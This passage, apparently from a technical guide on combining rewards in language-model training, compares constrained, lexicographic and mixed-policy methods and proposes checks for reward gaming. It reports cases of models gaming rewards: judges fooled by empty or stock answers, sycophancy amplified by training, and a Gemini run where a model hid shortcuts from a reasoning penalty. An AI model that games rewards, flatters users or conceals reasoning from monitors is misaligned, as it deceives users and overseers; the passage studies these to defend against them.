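The run that treated the auxiliary reward as a constraint is the clearest case. Its auxiliary weight fell whenever more than half of the responses earned the auxiliary reward, and once that happened it reached zero within about 20 steps. From then on the model was trained on correctness alone, as in the second row of the accuracy table. It did not recover. In the brevity setting, nearly every response was a guess by then, so GRPO could only compare guesses. A formula for the best policy depends only on the current reward and the reference model, so it gives the same policy for this run as for the one that reached 31%.

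## Alternatives to a fixed weighted sum

People who build Markov logic networks rarely guess the weights. They measure how often each rule holds, or state how often it should, and an algorithm finds the weights that produce those rates. A developer can set reward weights the same way.

### Weights that follow from target rates

The standard method for MLNs is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed world as probable as possible. The logarithm of a world's probability is its weighted sum minus log Z, and the slope of this with respect to wᵢ is

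observed count of rule i − expected count of rule i

where the expected count is the average under the current weights. The weight goes up while the rule holds more often in the data than in the network, and it settles when the two counts agree. For the single rule R(x) ⇒ S(x) on one object, the rule holds with probability 75% at weight 0. If it holds in 95% of observed cases, the weight rises to 1.85.

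Dymetman proves that the distribution in an exponential family that matches the observed averages is closer to the data, in KL divergence, than any other distribution in the family. Dymetman also proves that it is the closest to the base distribution among all distributions with those averages.

The second fact applies to reward training. Suppose a developer wants the policy closest to the reference model that reaches a target average tᵢ on each component reward. That policy has the exponential form, and its rule weights θᵢ follow the update

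new θᵢ = old θᵢ + step size × (tᵢ − current average of rᵢ)

Here θᵢ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while its objective is below the target. The update is the same as for Markov logic weights, except that a target replaces the observed count. Dymetman credits Khalifa and colleagues with an early use of such targets for language models in 2021. The comparison with Markov logic weights follows from the formulas but is not a published finding.

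In the earlier example with four kinds of response, the reference model is correct 30% of the time and brief 12% of the time. Targets of 80% correct and 50% brief give rule weights of 2.63 and 2.47. On an easier problem, where the reference model is correct 60% of the time and, independently, brief 40% of the time, those weights would produce correct responses 95% of the time and brief ones 89% of the time. Meeting the same targets on that problem takes weights of 0.98 and 0.41. A developer who sets one target for the average over all prompts gets one set of weights, so results above the target on easy problems can offset results below it on hard ones.

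Some targets cannot be met. If the reference model never writes a response that is both correct and brief, the two rates cannot add up to more than 100%. With targets of 80% and 50%, the multipliers would then grow without limit.

The developer may also want to maximise a primary reward R₀ under the usual KL penalty. The best policy then maximises R₀ + Σ λᵢrᵢ minus the penalty, with the multipliers λᵢ as fixed weights. So constrained training ends at an ordinary weighted sum, but it adds a way to find the weights. Changing β alters the influence of R₀, so the multipliers have to be found again.

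Changing the domain has the same consequence. In the smoking network, 27% of people smoke on average in a group of three, and 0.8% in a group of ten. An extra weight of 0.39 on Smokes(x) brings the average in the larger group back to 27%. But a target for an average does not control how successes and failures occur together, and in this case there is a 27% chance that all ten people smoke and a 72% chance that nobody does.

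### Constrained training

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used multipliers to stop a model from pushing a reward past the point where it is useful. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap with a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures in place of human judgment. As either reward rose, this average rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which the average peaked the proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two proxy points they found separately.

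Their two best versions keep the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring each reward to reach either at least its proxy point or exactly that point. The exact version is closer to fitting an MLN, since a multiplier can turn negative and pull a reward back down. Both versions beat fixed weights chosen after ten trial runs, the same number the researchers used to find the proxy points. The exact version did slightly better than the other, and it was more stable than fixed weights when training lasted three times as long.

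The result depended on accurate thresholds. Performance levelled off early when they were 10% too low, and the model pushed the rewards beyond their useful range when they were 10% too high. Finding the thresholds required access to the true evaluation, which developers usually lack. The researchers also tried adjusting the thresholds within a single, longer run, which saved computation but sometimes stopped at a local optimum.

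Convergence is also a problem. A shortfall raises the multiplier, the policy overshoots, the multiplier falls, and the cycle can repeat. Moskovitz and colleagues note that the theory guarantees a solution only for the average over training, while developers deploy the final model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this with a method whose final policy converges. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the exact version with a language model as the scorer. The function that kept multipliers between −1 and 1 made them react too slowly, so the paper used simple clipping instead.

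In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) made harmlessness a constraint on helpfulness. Their cost model gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. They wanted every response to score at most zero, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead.

A model can game a limit on its average harm score. Suppose harmful responses score 2 and harmless ones score −0.5. Limiting the average to zero then allows 20% of responses to be harmful. If the model makes its harmless responses more cautious, so that they score −2, the same limit allows 50%. Dai and colleagues add a constant to the average to tighten the limit, but the model can still offset harmful responses with more cautious harmless ones. A target for the share of harmful responses would prevent this, provided that the classifier is accurate.

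Over three rounds of training on a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The multiplier probably explains only part of this drop, because from the second round on the researchers also added prompts that had broken the previous model. They also compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The model lost harmlessness at weights of 0.5 or less and helpfulness at weights of 5 or more. Weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the multiplier, with GPT-4 as judge. In theory some fixed weight has the same optimum as the multiplier, so the multiplier's advantage would have to come from reaching a weight they did not test or from how the weight changed during training.

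Annotators also agreed with one another more often when they judged the objectives separately, at 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also take images, uses the update

new ln λ = old ln λ + step size × λ × average cost

The factor λ makes a small multiplier slow to grow back. If the step size times the average cost is 0.1, λ takes about 90 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, and about 990 to rise from 0.01 to 1. A model that has met its constraint for a long time could therefore become harmful well before the penalty is large again.

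*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for offering no formal guarantee that the trained model meets the constraint, and replaces Safe RLHF's constraint on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor to Safe RLHF that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The method the paper itself proposes balances reward against cost during text generation, without changing the model.

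A constraint also does nothing for an objective it does not cover. In the run by Li and colleagues, the constraint applied to the auxiliary reward, and guessing satisfied it.

### Objectives in strict order

A constraint needs a target, and a developer may not know what level of safety or accuracy is achievable. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) removes the need for a target by ranking the objectives. The agent maximises the top reward, then maximises the next one among the policies that are best on the top reward, and so on.

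In one version, the agent estimates the value of each action for each objective. It discards every action that falls more than a tolerance τ below the best on the top objective, then repeats this with the next objective on the actions that remain. Another version works directly on the policy. It records the level k₁ that the policy reaches on the top objective and maximises the second subject to

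top objective ≥ k₁ − τ

with a multiplier on the top objective. All the objectives train at once, with slower learning rates for the lower ones, so each update again follows a weighted sum with changing weights.

Suppose one policy solves 70% of problems at 80% of the maximum length, and another solves 69.9% at 20%. The longer one wins if there is no tolerance for differences in accuracy, but a tolerance of half a percentage point is enough for the shorter one to win. A developer would struggle to enforce a much smaller tolerance, because the standard error of a 70% score on 500 test problems is 2 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.1 percentage points would take 210,000 problems.

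Small losses can also add up over many steps. For the action-by-action version, Skalse and colleagues bound the eventual loss on the top objective by τ/(1 − γ), where τ is the tolerance and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1. Their proof of exact convergence needs a tolerance smaller than the smallest difference between the values of two actions, which is unknown in advance. Their safety guarantee covers only the final policy, not behavior during training.

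A reward described as "lexicographic" does not always follow this ordering. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a language model to propose scientific ideas, uses the term for a reward based on a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of primary and secondary items it meets, to give a denser signal early in training. An idea that meets three primary and four secondary items therefore scores 7, and meeting a fourth primary item lowers its score to 4. By the dominance bound, a weighted sum with a weight of 5 on each primary item and 1 on each secondary item would rank the two versions correctly.

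Later methods enforce the priority order in each update. If accuracy improves in the direction (1, 0) and brevity in the direction (−0.5, 1), a step towards brevity reduces accuracy. Removing the part that opposes accuracy leaves (0, 1), which does not reduce accuracy as long as the step is small. *LPPG-RL* (2025) builds on the work of Skalse and colleagues and uses projected updates of this kind.

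Jang and Campos (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, apply a priority ordering of objectives to language models with 30 billion parameters. They train a single student from specialist models, each trained on one reward. For each response the student writes, the method goes down the list of objectives and selects the specialist for the first one that needs improvement. It then removes any part of that specialist's correction that opposes a higher-priority specialist. On three mathematics benchmarks, the student kept more of the top-priority abilities than students trained with the other methods tested. Choosing specialists in order worked better than choosing them at random, and the removal step improved results further.

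Specialists may also help when none of the sampled responses is correct. In that case the accuracy reward gives no direction, so projection has no accuracy direction to preserve. A specialist in accuracy still provides one, because it assigns probabilities to the student's next tokens even if the student never succeeds.

### Rewards that combine like a logical "and"

Constraints and rankings both treat the objectives differently from one another. If a response simply has to be good in every respect, the developer can change the scores before adding them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, begin with the policy they want, which is

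π_ref(y) · P(y is good)^(1/β) / Z

The exponential formula produces this policy when the reward is log P(y is good). If "good" were either true or false, the result would be a Markov logic network with infinite weight on being good.

The probability comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons. Such a model predicts that people prefer one response to another with probability σ(difference in scores), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. They also assume that, for a given response, the judgments on different properties are independent. The probabilities then multiply and their logarithms add up:

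R(y) = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ(y) − score of the reference response on i)

Their example compares two responses on two properties. The balanced response is good with probability 90% on each property, and the lopsided one with probability 45% on one and 99% on the other. Adding the raw scores multiplies the odds, which gives 81 for both responses, so training favours neither. Adding the transformed scores multiplies the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the lopsided one, so at β = 1 training favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

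The transformation also reduces the reward for improving a response that is already good. Raising the probability from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the response's odds by 10 with raw scores but by only 1.01 with transformed ones. The reduction matters because a reward model can hardly distinguish two such responses.

The researchers trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless, trying nine fixed weightings of the raw scores and a range of KL penalties. The transformed sum beat the best raw sum, with the largest gap where the model had moved far from the original. It also did better when they sampled up to 191 responses from the untrained model and picked the highest-scoring one. Because that test involves no reward training, the better combination of scores must explain at least part of the improvement. In runs on one objective at a time, the transformation reduced two known exploits: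 formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

The choice of reference response implicitly weights the rewards. One more point of raw score adds 0.92 to the reward for a response 3 points below the reference, 0.38 for one at the reference, and 0.03 for one 3 points above it. Raising the reference for helpfulness therefore makes training concentrate on helpfulness for longer. The transformation did worse than raw scores when the reference score was fixed at zero for every prompt.

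The formula itself causes some failures. If two scorers always agree and each approves with probability p, the probability that both approve is also p, but the formula uses p² and so counts the same property twice. The formula also does not rank properties by importance, so a response with a 99% chance of being correct and a 1% chance of being brief gets the same reward as one with the figures reversed.

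For yes-or-no checks, the transformation is equivalent to a fixed weight in an ordinary sum. With a reference of 0.5, scores of 0 and 1 become −0.97 and −0.47, a difference of 0.5, so the check has the same effect as one with a weight of 0.5. The transformation would therefore not have prevented the collapses that Li and colleagues found.

### Weights that change during training

Constrained training adjusts weights to reach a target, but Lu and colleagues adjust them without one, on the principle that training should focus where there is the most room for improvement. They tried two methods on the mathematics tasks described earlier.

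One method keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest checkpoint extends the range of trade-offs found so far. This should have no effect under GRPO, because a common factor cancels. Yet Lu and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% with the weights that favour accuracy and fell from 83.2% to 82.5% with equal weights. Differences this small between their GRPO runs are probably noise.

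The other method changes the weights themselves. Each objective has a gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters should move to improve it. The update is

new wᵢ ∝ old wᵢ × exp(step size × (gradient of i · sum of all gradients))

so an objective gains weight if its gradient is large and agrees with the others. Suppose accuracy, clarity and brevity have gradients (1, 0), (0.8, 0.2) and (−0.5, 0.5). Their products with the sum are 1.30, 1.18 and −0.30. From equal weights, one update with step size 0.5 gives 42%, 39% and 19%.

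In the experiments the weight on conciseness fell to about 20%, and most of the difference went to accuracy. The table compares this method with fixed equal weights, as averages over each run's Pareto-optimal checkpoints:

| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Equal | 83.0% | 861 | 96.0% |
| GRPO | Adjusted | 83.6% | 650 | 98.0% |
| REINFORCE | Equal | 76.0% | 1,336 | 85.0% |
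| REINFORCE | Adjusted | 80.2% | 1,202 | 86.8% |
| RLOO | Equal | 82.0% | 847 | 93.7% |
| RLOO | Adjusted | 82.0% | 701 | 98.0% |

Responses became shorter even though the weight on conciseness had decreased. Lu and colleagues explain that the model quickly learns to be concise and then needs little further incentive. They left out the KL penalty and practically switched off the limit on update size, so the exponential formula does not describe these runs.

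The rule does not account for which objective matters. If no sampled response is correct, accuracy has no gradient, and the weight shifts to whatever the model can already improve. With two objectives and a brevity gradient of norm 1, a single update raises brevity's weight from 50% to 62%. The adaptive weights of Yuan and colleagues favour the component that lags behind, so they would shift toward accuracy instead.

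Another option is to use one reward at a time. In *FlowTTS-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a speech synthesiser on intelligibility, sound quality and similarity to a speaker's voice. Training on a single reward often led to gaming. They then randomly assigned each prompt one of the rewards, which keeps the rewards from interfering within a group. On average, this pushes the model in nearly the same direction as a weighted sum of normalised rewards, but with more noise. The weighted sum converged faster and more steadily.

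### Separate policies, mixed afterwards

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* postpones the choice of weights until after training. Its method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward and one "negative" policy for responses that fail on any reward. The policies share one network and differ only in a learned prefix. To choose the next token, PRISM takes a weighted sum of the policies' scores for each candidate, with weight αₖ on the policy for reward k and −γ on the negative policy. The weights αₖ add up to 1 + γ.

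If every policy were the ideal exponential one, multiplying them together would give

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((Σ αₖRₖ(y) − γψ(y))/β) / Z

where ψ is a penalty that is large whenever any one reward is low. The ideal mixture is therefore the best policy for a weighted sum with an added penalty for failure.

Like the earlier rule that rewards only the lower score, this penalty can make a compromise win. Suppose the three answers about a medicine score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), ψ is 1 minus the lower score, and the positive weights are equal. With γ = 0.5, the totals are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30. The compromise wins whenever γ is above one third. The paper's experiments on steering the mixture used γ = 0.05, which is far too small for the compromise to win in this example.

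The formula applies to whole responses, but PRISM mixes the policies one token at a time. Suppose two policies each open with a list 90% of the time and with a paragraph 10% of the time. After a list, one almost always continues with details and the other with warnings, and each gives the other's continuation a probability of 0.01%. After a paragraph, both write the same text. Under the formula, an equal mixture of whole responses would open with a list only 15% of the time, because the policies disagree about what follows a list. The token-by-token mixture would still do so 90% of the time.

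The researchers tested PRISM on two sets of science questions. The table averages three percentages: correct format, correct answer, and both.

| Model | Untrained | Sum (GRPO) | Product (GRPO) | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 16.1 | 41.4 | 44.4 | 45.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 26.8 | 63.2 | 54.3 | 63.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 43.6 | 68.7 | 67.6 | 68.0 | 69.3 |

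PRISM's published figure for the smaller Qwen model is 71.3, but one of the averages used to calculate it does not match its three components. Calculating that average like the others lowers PRISM's figure to 65.9 and its lead from 8.0 points to 2.6.

Much of the large gain on DeepSeek-R1 came from format. On GPQA, the harder set, 81% of PRISM's answers had the right format, compared with 26% of GDPO's, while accuracy was 33.0% for PRISM and 28.3% for GDPO. On the larger Qwen model, every method lowered GPQA accuracy from the untrained model's 33.9%, and PRISM lowered it least, to 31.9%. The product column is also a later test of combining rewards like a logical "and", since a product is high only if every factor is. The product beat the sum on one model and lost to it on the other two.

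On a tool-use test, PRISM's accuracy was 36.2% and GDPO's was 36.4%, so PRISM had no advantage there. Removing PRISM's negative policy lowered its accuracy to 34.8%, and merging its positive policies into one lowered it to 34.4%. Raising a policy's weight after training improved the corresponding measure, so a developer can change the balance without retraining. PRISM needs extra computation for every token because the network has to run once for each policy.

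Training the policies separately does not make the rewards harder to game. A policy that specialises in brevity is rewarded for writing almost nothing, and the mixture takes on that tendency in proportion to that policy's weight. PRISM limits this by sampling its training responses from the mixture, so no specialist trains only on its own output.

### Requirements and remaining weaknesses

| Method | What the developer must know in advance | Gaming it removes | Gaming it leaves |
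|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained training | A reachable target for each constrained reward | Pushing a reward past its useful range, if the target is exact | Very safe responses that offset harmful ones in the average |
| Strict order | The ranking, and the loss on each objective that is small enough to ignore | Giving up more of the top objective than the tolerance allows | Flaws in the top reward itself, and failures during training |
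| Log-sigmoid sum | A reference response or score for each objective and prompt | Making up for a poor score on one objective with an excellent one on another | The same exchanges as before when the rewards are yes-or-no checks |
| Gradient-based weights | A step size, but no priorities | Continued pressure on objectives that the model has already learned | A shift towards easy objectives when the important one gives no signal |
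| Mixed policies | Nothing about the balance until after training | Trade-offs caused by conflicting updates to one policy | Exploits that each policy learns from its own reward |

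## Testing a weighted reward for gaming

Most of the failures described so far left signs that a developer could have looked for, in some cases before training began. The eight checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Four need only the reward and some responses from the reference model, and the other four are run alongside training. Researchers have used most of them separately, but nobody appears to have published them as one procedure.

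An invented reward serves as the example, and all its figures are invented too. A company trains an assistant to answer customers' questions from its help pages, using the reward

R = 1 × correct + 0.1 × pages cited + 0.5 × friendly

Language-model judges decide whether a response is correct and whether it is friendly, and each verdict counts as 1 or 0. On a typical question, the reference model responds like this:

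| Response | Share | Correct | Pages cited | Friendly | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 30% | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Correct and friendly | 10% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Wrong and friendly | 25% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Wrong and plain | 35% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The average reward is 0.715. Every correct response in the table scores higher than every wrong one, so the weights look safe.

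### Before training

The developer first lists how much of one component makes up for a loss in another. Being friendly every time is worth 50 percentage points of accuracy, and each cited page is worth 10. So if two assistants cite the same number of pages, one that is 80% accurate and never friendly gets the same reward as one that is 30% accurate and always friendly. If the company would not accept that trade-off, the weights are wrong regardless of how training turns out.

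The weights also set an exchange rate for risk. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) used published rewards for self-driving cars to compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine rewards described in enough detail, seven scored the crash higher. The paper then calculated the crash rate above which staying parked would score higher than driving. Even under the strictest reward, driving scored higher at 2,000 times the estimated crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

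The assistant's equivalent of staying parked is a friendly admission that it does not know, which scores 0.5. A friendly guess that cites one page scores 0.6 even when it is wrong. Such a guess therefore always scores higher than admitting ignorance, however unlikely it is to be right.

Next, the developer scores an empty response, a very short one and a few stock phrases. "Thanks for your question! I hope this helps" earns 0.5 for friendliness. That is below the overall average, but the reference model's responses average only 0.31 on a question it never gets right, so training would favour the stock phrase on such hard questions.

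The developer should run these responses through the actual judges, because the judges may credit them with more than friendliness. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed to responses of under 30 tokens, such as "Solution", which the judge kept marking as correct. They then gave ten empty or stock responses to a range of judges, each of which also had the correct answer for comparison. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them on one set of questions:

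| Judge | A single space | "Thought process:" | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 76.8% | 73.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 49.7% | 67.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 9.8% | 11.7% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 28.9% | 10.4% |
| o1 | 0.3% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

These judges are old, but the results show that a larger judge is not always safer. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped, and fine-tuning a judge on 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers brought the error rate close to zero. Claims that the answer is correct are also worth testing. When *OPD Before RL* (2026) regraded responses that contained such claims and told the judge not to give credit for the claims alone, the scores fell.

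The third check recomputes the totals at ten times the usual length or number of items. In the example, a correct answer cites two pages. A friendly wrong answer that cites 20 scores 2.5, above the 1.7 for the best response in the table. Components with a fixed range pass the arithmetic of this check, but their judges may still score long answers too highly. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges can mark very long wrong answers as correct, so the developer should pad some wrong answers and have the judge score them again.

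For the fourth check, the developer samples from the reference model and estimates the covariances between components for each prompt. In the table, correctness has a covariance of −0.04 with friendliness and +0.24 with pages cited. Slightly increasing the weight on friendliness would therefore lower correctness, while slightly increasing the weight on pages cited would raise it.

The good result for citations is misleading. Suppose that one in a thousand of the reference model's responses is a friendly wrong answer with 20 citations. The covariance falls only slightly, to +0.23. But by the exponential formula, the best policy is 82% accurate at β = 0.5 and only 3% accurate at β = 0.1, where almost all of its responses are these padded wrong answers.

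The developer can look for such reversals without training by sampling N responses to each question and keeping the one with the highest reward. Increasing N has a similar effect to decreasing β. With N = 16, the selected response is correct 98% of the time. With N = 1,000, the samples include a padded answer that gets the highest reward on 63% of questions, so accuracy drops to 37%.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used both methods to study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question that contained a false belief, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of N ordinary responses increased sycophancy on those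 questions and reduced it on the rest. However, they show that the average scores are a reliable guide to the direction of the change only when optimisation is light, because a few agreeing answers with very high scores can reverse it when optimisation is stronger.

After these four checks, the company changes the reward to count at most two citations and to give the friendliness bonus only to correct answers. The new bonus has a covariance of +0.06 with correctness, and the stock phrase now earns nothing as long as the correctness judge rejects it.

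Admitting ignorance also earns nothing, while a wrong guess with one citation still earns 0.1. The company could give an admission 0.6, so that a friendly answer is worth attempting only if it has more than a 31% chance of being right. But then an assistant that always said it did not know would earn 0.60, slightly more than the reference model's average of 0.59 under the new reward. *Reward (Mis)design* discusses the same problem with cars, which may learn to stay parked if the penalty for collisions is too large. It suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. The company could likewise start the score for admitting ignorance at zero and raise it as the assistant improves.

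### During training

The developer logs every component separately because the total can rise even when one component falls. Suppose the company had trained on its original reward, and the average total had risen from 0.72 to 1.10. Accuracy could have fallen from 40% to 35% while friendliness rose from 35% to 70% and citations rose from 1.4 to 4 per response.

The log should also record how often each component differs between responses to the same prompt. At one checkpoint in *OPD Before RL*, all eight responses earned full marks on the rubric in 41.2% of groups. In those groups, only length penalties or other terms could make the rewards differ. If only a length penalty differs, even a tiny one has a large effect under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

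When an odd habit appears in the responses, the developer can edit it out of a few of them, change nothing else and score them again. *Reward (Mis)design* recommends this test for loopholes. If the edited responses score lower, the reward is encouraging the habit.

The developer also needs a measure of the true objective that is not part of the sum. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) points out that the score a model is trained on will rise whether or not the model improves. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* has two judges grade the model on questions unlike those in training. One is the training judge, and the other is a stronger model from a different family. A growing gap between their scores suggests gaming. The paper argues that a fixed bias in either judge cannot make the gap grow or hide its growth.

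But a judge's bias can depend on the response. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and defines gaming as growth in the bias while true quality fails to rise. If both judges give long answers higher scores, their scores rise together as the answers get longer, and the gap between them stays small. So besides using a different model, the held-out measure should use different information, such as hidden tests or human labels. Mahmoud and colleagues got opposite verdicts from the same kind of judges depending on whether the judges could see the rubric. In the example, the company has its support staff mark a sample of answers at each checkpoint.

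The seventh check repeats the weight sweep on a model of another size. In the sweep by Li and colleagues, a weighting that worked on one model failed on a smaller one. Larger models can also be the riskier ones. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers fine-tuned models to game tasks where gaming did minor harm, and successful gaming of tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Gaming generalised more in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Each run in the sweep should also last as long as the final run. *Reward (Mis)design* suggests that designers who tune a reward by trial and error usually train for longer in the final run, so behaviour that takes time to develop would not appear in the trials.

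Finally, the developer changes one weight slightly and compares the effect with the covariance rule's prediction. Under the company's new reward with β = 0.5, the best policy is 89.6% accurate, and 42.6% of its responses are both correct and friendly. Raising the friendliness weight from 0.5 to 0.6 should add about 4.9 percentage points to the share of correct and friendly responses and about 0.9 points to accuracy.

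Suppose the share of responses that the judges rate correct and friendly rises by 5 points, but accuracy as measured by the support staff falls by 3. The correctness judge has probably begun to accept friendly wrong answers. If nothing changes, training may be far from the optimum, or the algorithm may be cancelling the weight. If everything changes more than predicted, the KL penalty is probably weaker than expected from β, which can happen under GRPO.

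If this check uses 2,000 labelled responses from each run, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1 percentage point. That is enough data to detect a fall of 3 points but not a rise of 0.9, which would take about 9,000 responses per run to confirm. Two runs with identical weights can also differ, so the developer should repeat the original run to find out by how much.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

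In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training reward weights and combines many signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data.

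Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

If the algorithm rescales the total reward, as GRPO does, a new signal can dilute the primary signal without changing its weight, especially if the two conflict. OpenAI's account does not give the weights or the algorithm, so this is only a possible mechanism.

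A held-out measure of sycophancy is the check most likely to have caught the problem. OpenAI had no such test in its release process and has since added one. It did run A/B tests of the new model with a small number of users, and the results were good. But those tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had just become part of the reward, so they were a poor substitute for a held-out measure. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it.

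The covariance check could have given a warning before training if someone had measured how agreement varied with the combined reward on questions containing a false belief. Experiments by Shapira and colleagues show that this can work. Running the check on each new signal separately might have missed the problem, just as OpenAI's separate tests of each change did. A list of exchange rates would have shown how much of the primary signal a thumbs-up could replace, but not that flattery earns a thumbs-up. Logging each signal separately might have shown the primary signal weakening. Scoring stock phrases or very long responses would probably have revealed nothing, because the flattering responses were neither empty nor padded.

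### Penalized reasoning in a Google training run

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

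If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, while the number it took without mentioning them rose from 11 to 46. Counting suspicious words in the reasoning would have suggested a large improvement.

The penalty applied only when the model took a shortcut and also wrote about it, so the model could avoid it by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less. The odds that a shortcut went unmentioned rose by a factor of 4.5, which in the exponential formula corresponds to a rule weight of about 1.5 against mentioning it. The penalty alone would also have made shortcuts rarer, but they became more common, presumably because they earned reward on the tasks. In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the penalty, mentions of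 shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

A small extension of the stock-phrase check would have caught the mistake before training. The developer scores one solution twice, once with reasoning that mentions a shortcut and once with reasoning that does not. If the reasoning is not meant to affect the penalty, the two scores should be identical. During training, a held-out measure of shortcuts in the solutions alone would have caught the mistake.

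The exchange rates and the test at ten times the length would have missed the problem, because both assume the reward works as the developer believes it does. Logging the penalty separately might have made matters worse, because a falling penalty looks like success. The covariance between shortcuts and the penalty would also have been reassuring. At the start the model mentioned 89% of its shortcuts, so responses with shortcuts scored lower on the penalty component, and the covariance rule would have predicted that a heavier penalty makes shortcuts rarer. Only a separate estimate for shortcuts the model didn't mention would have shown that they escaped the penalty.
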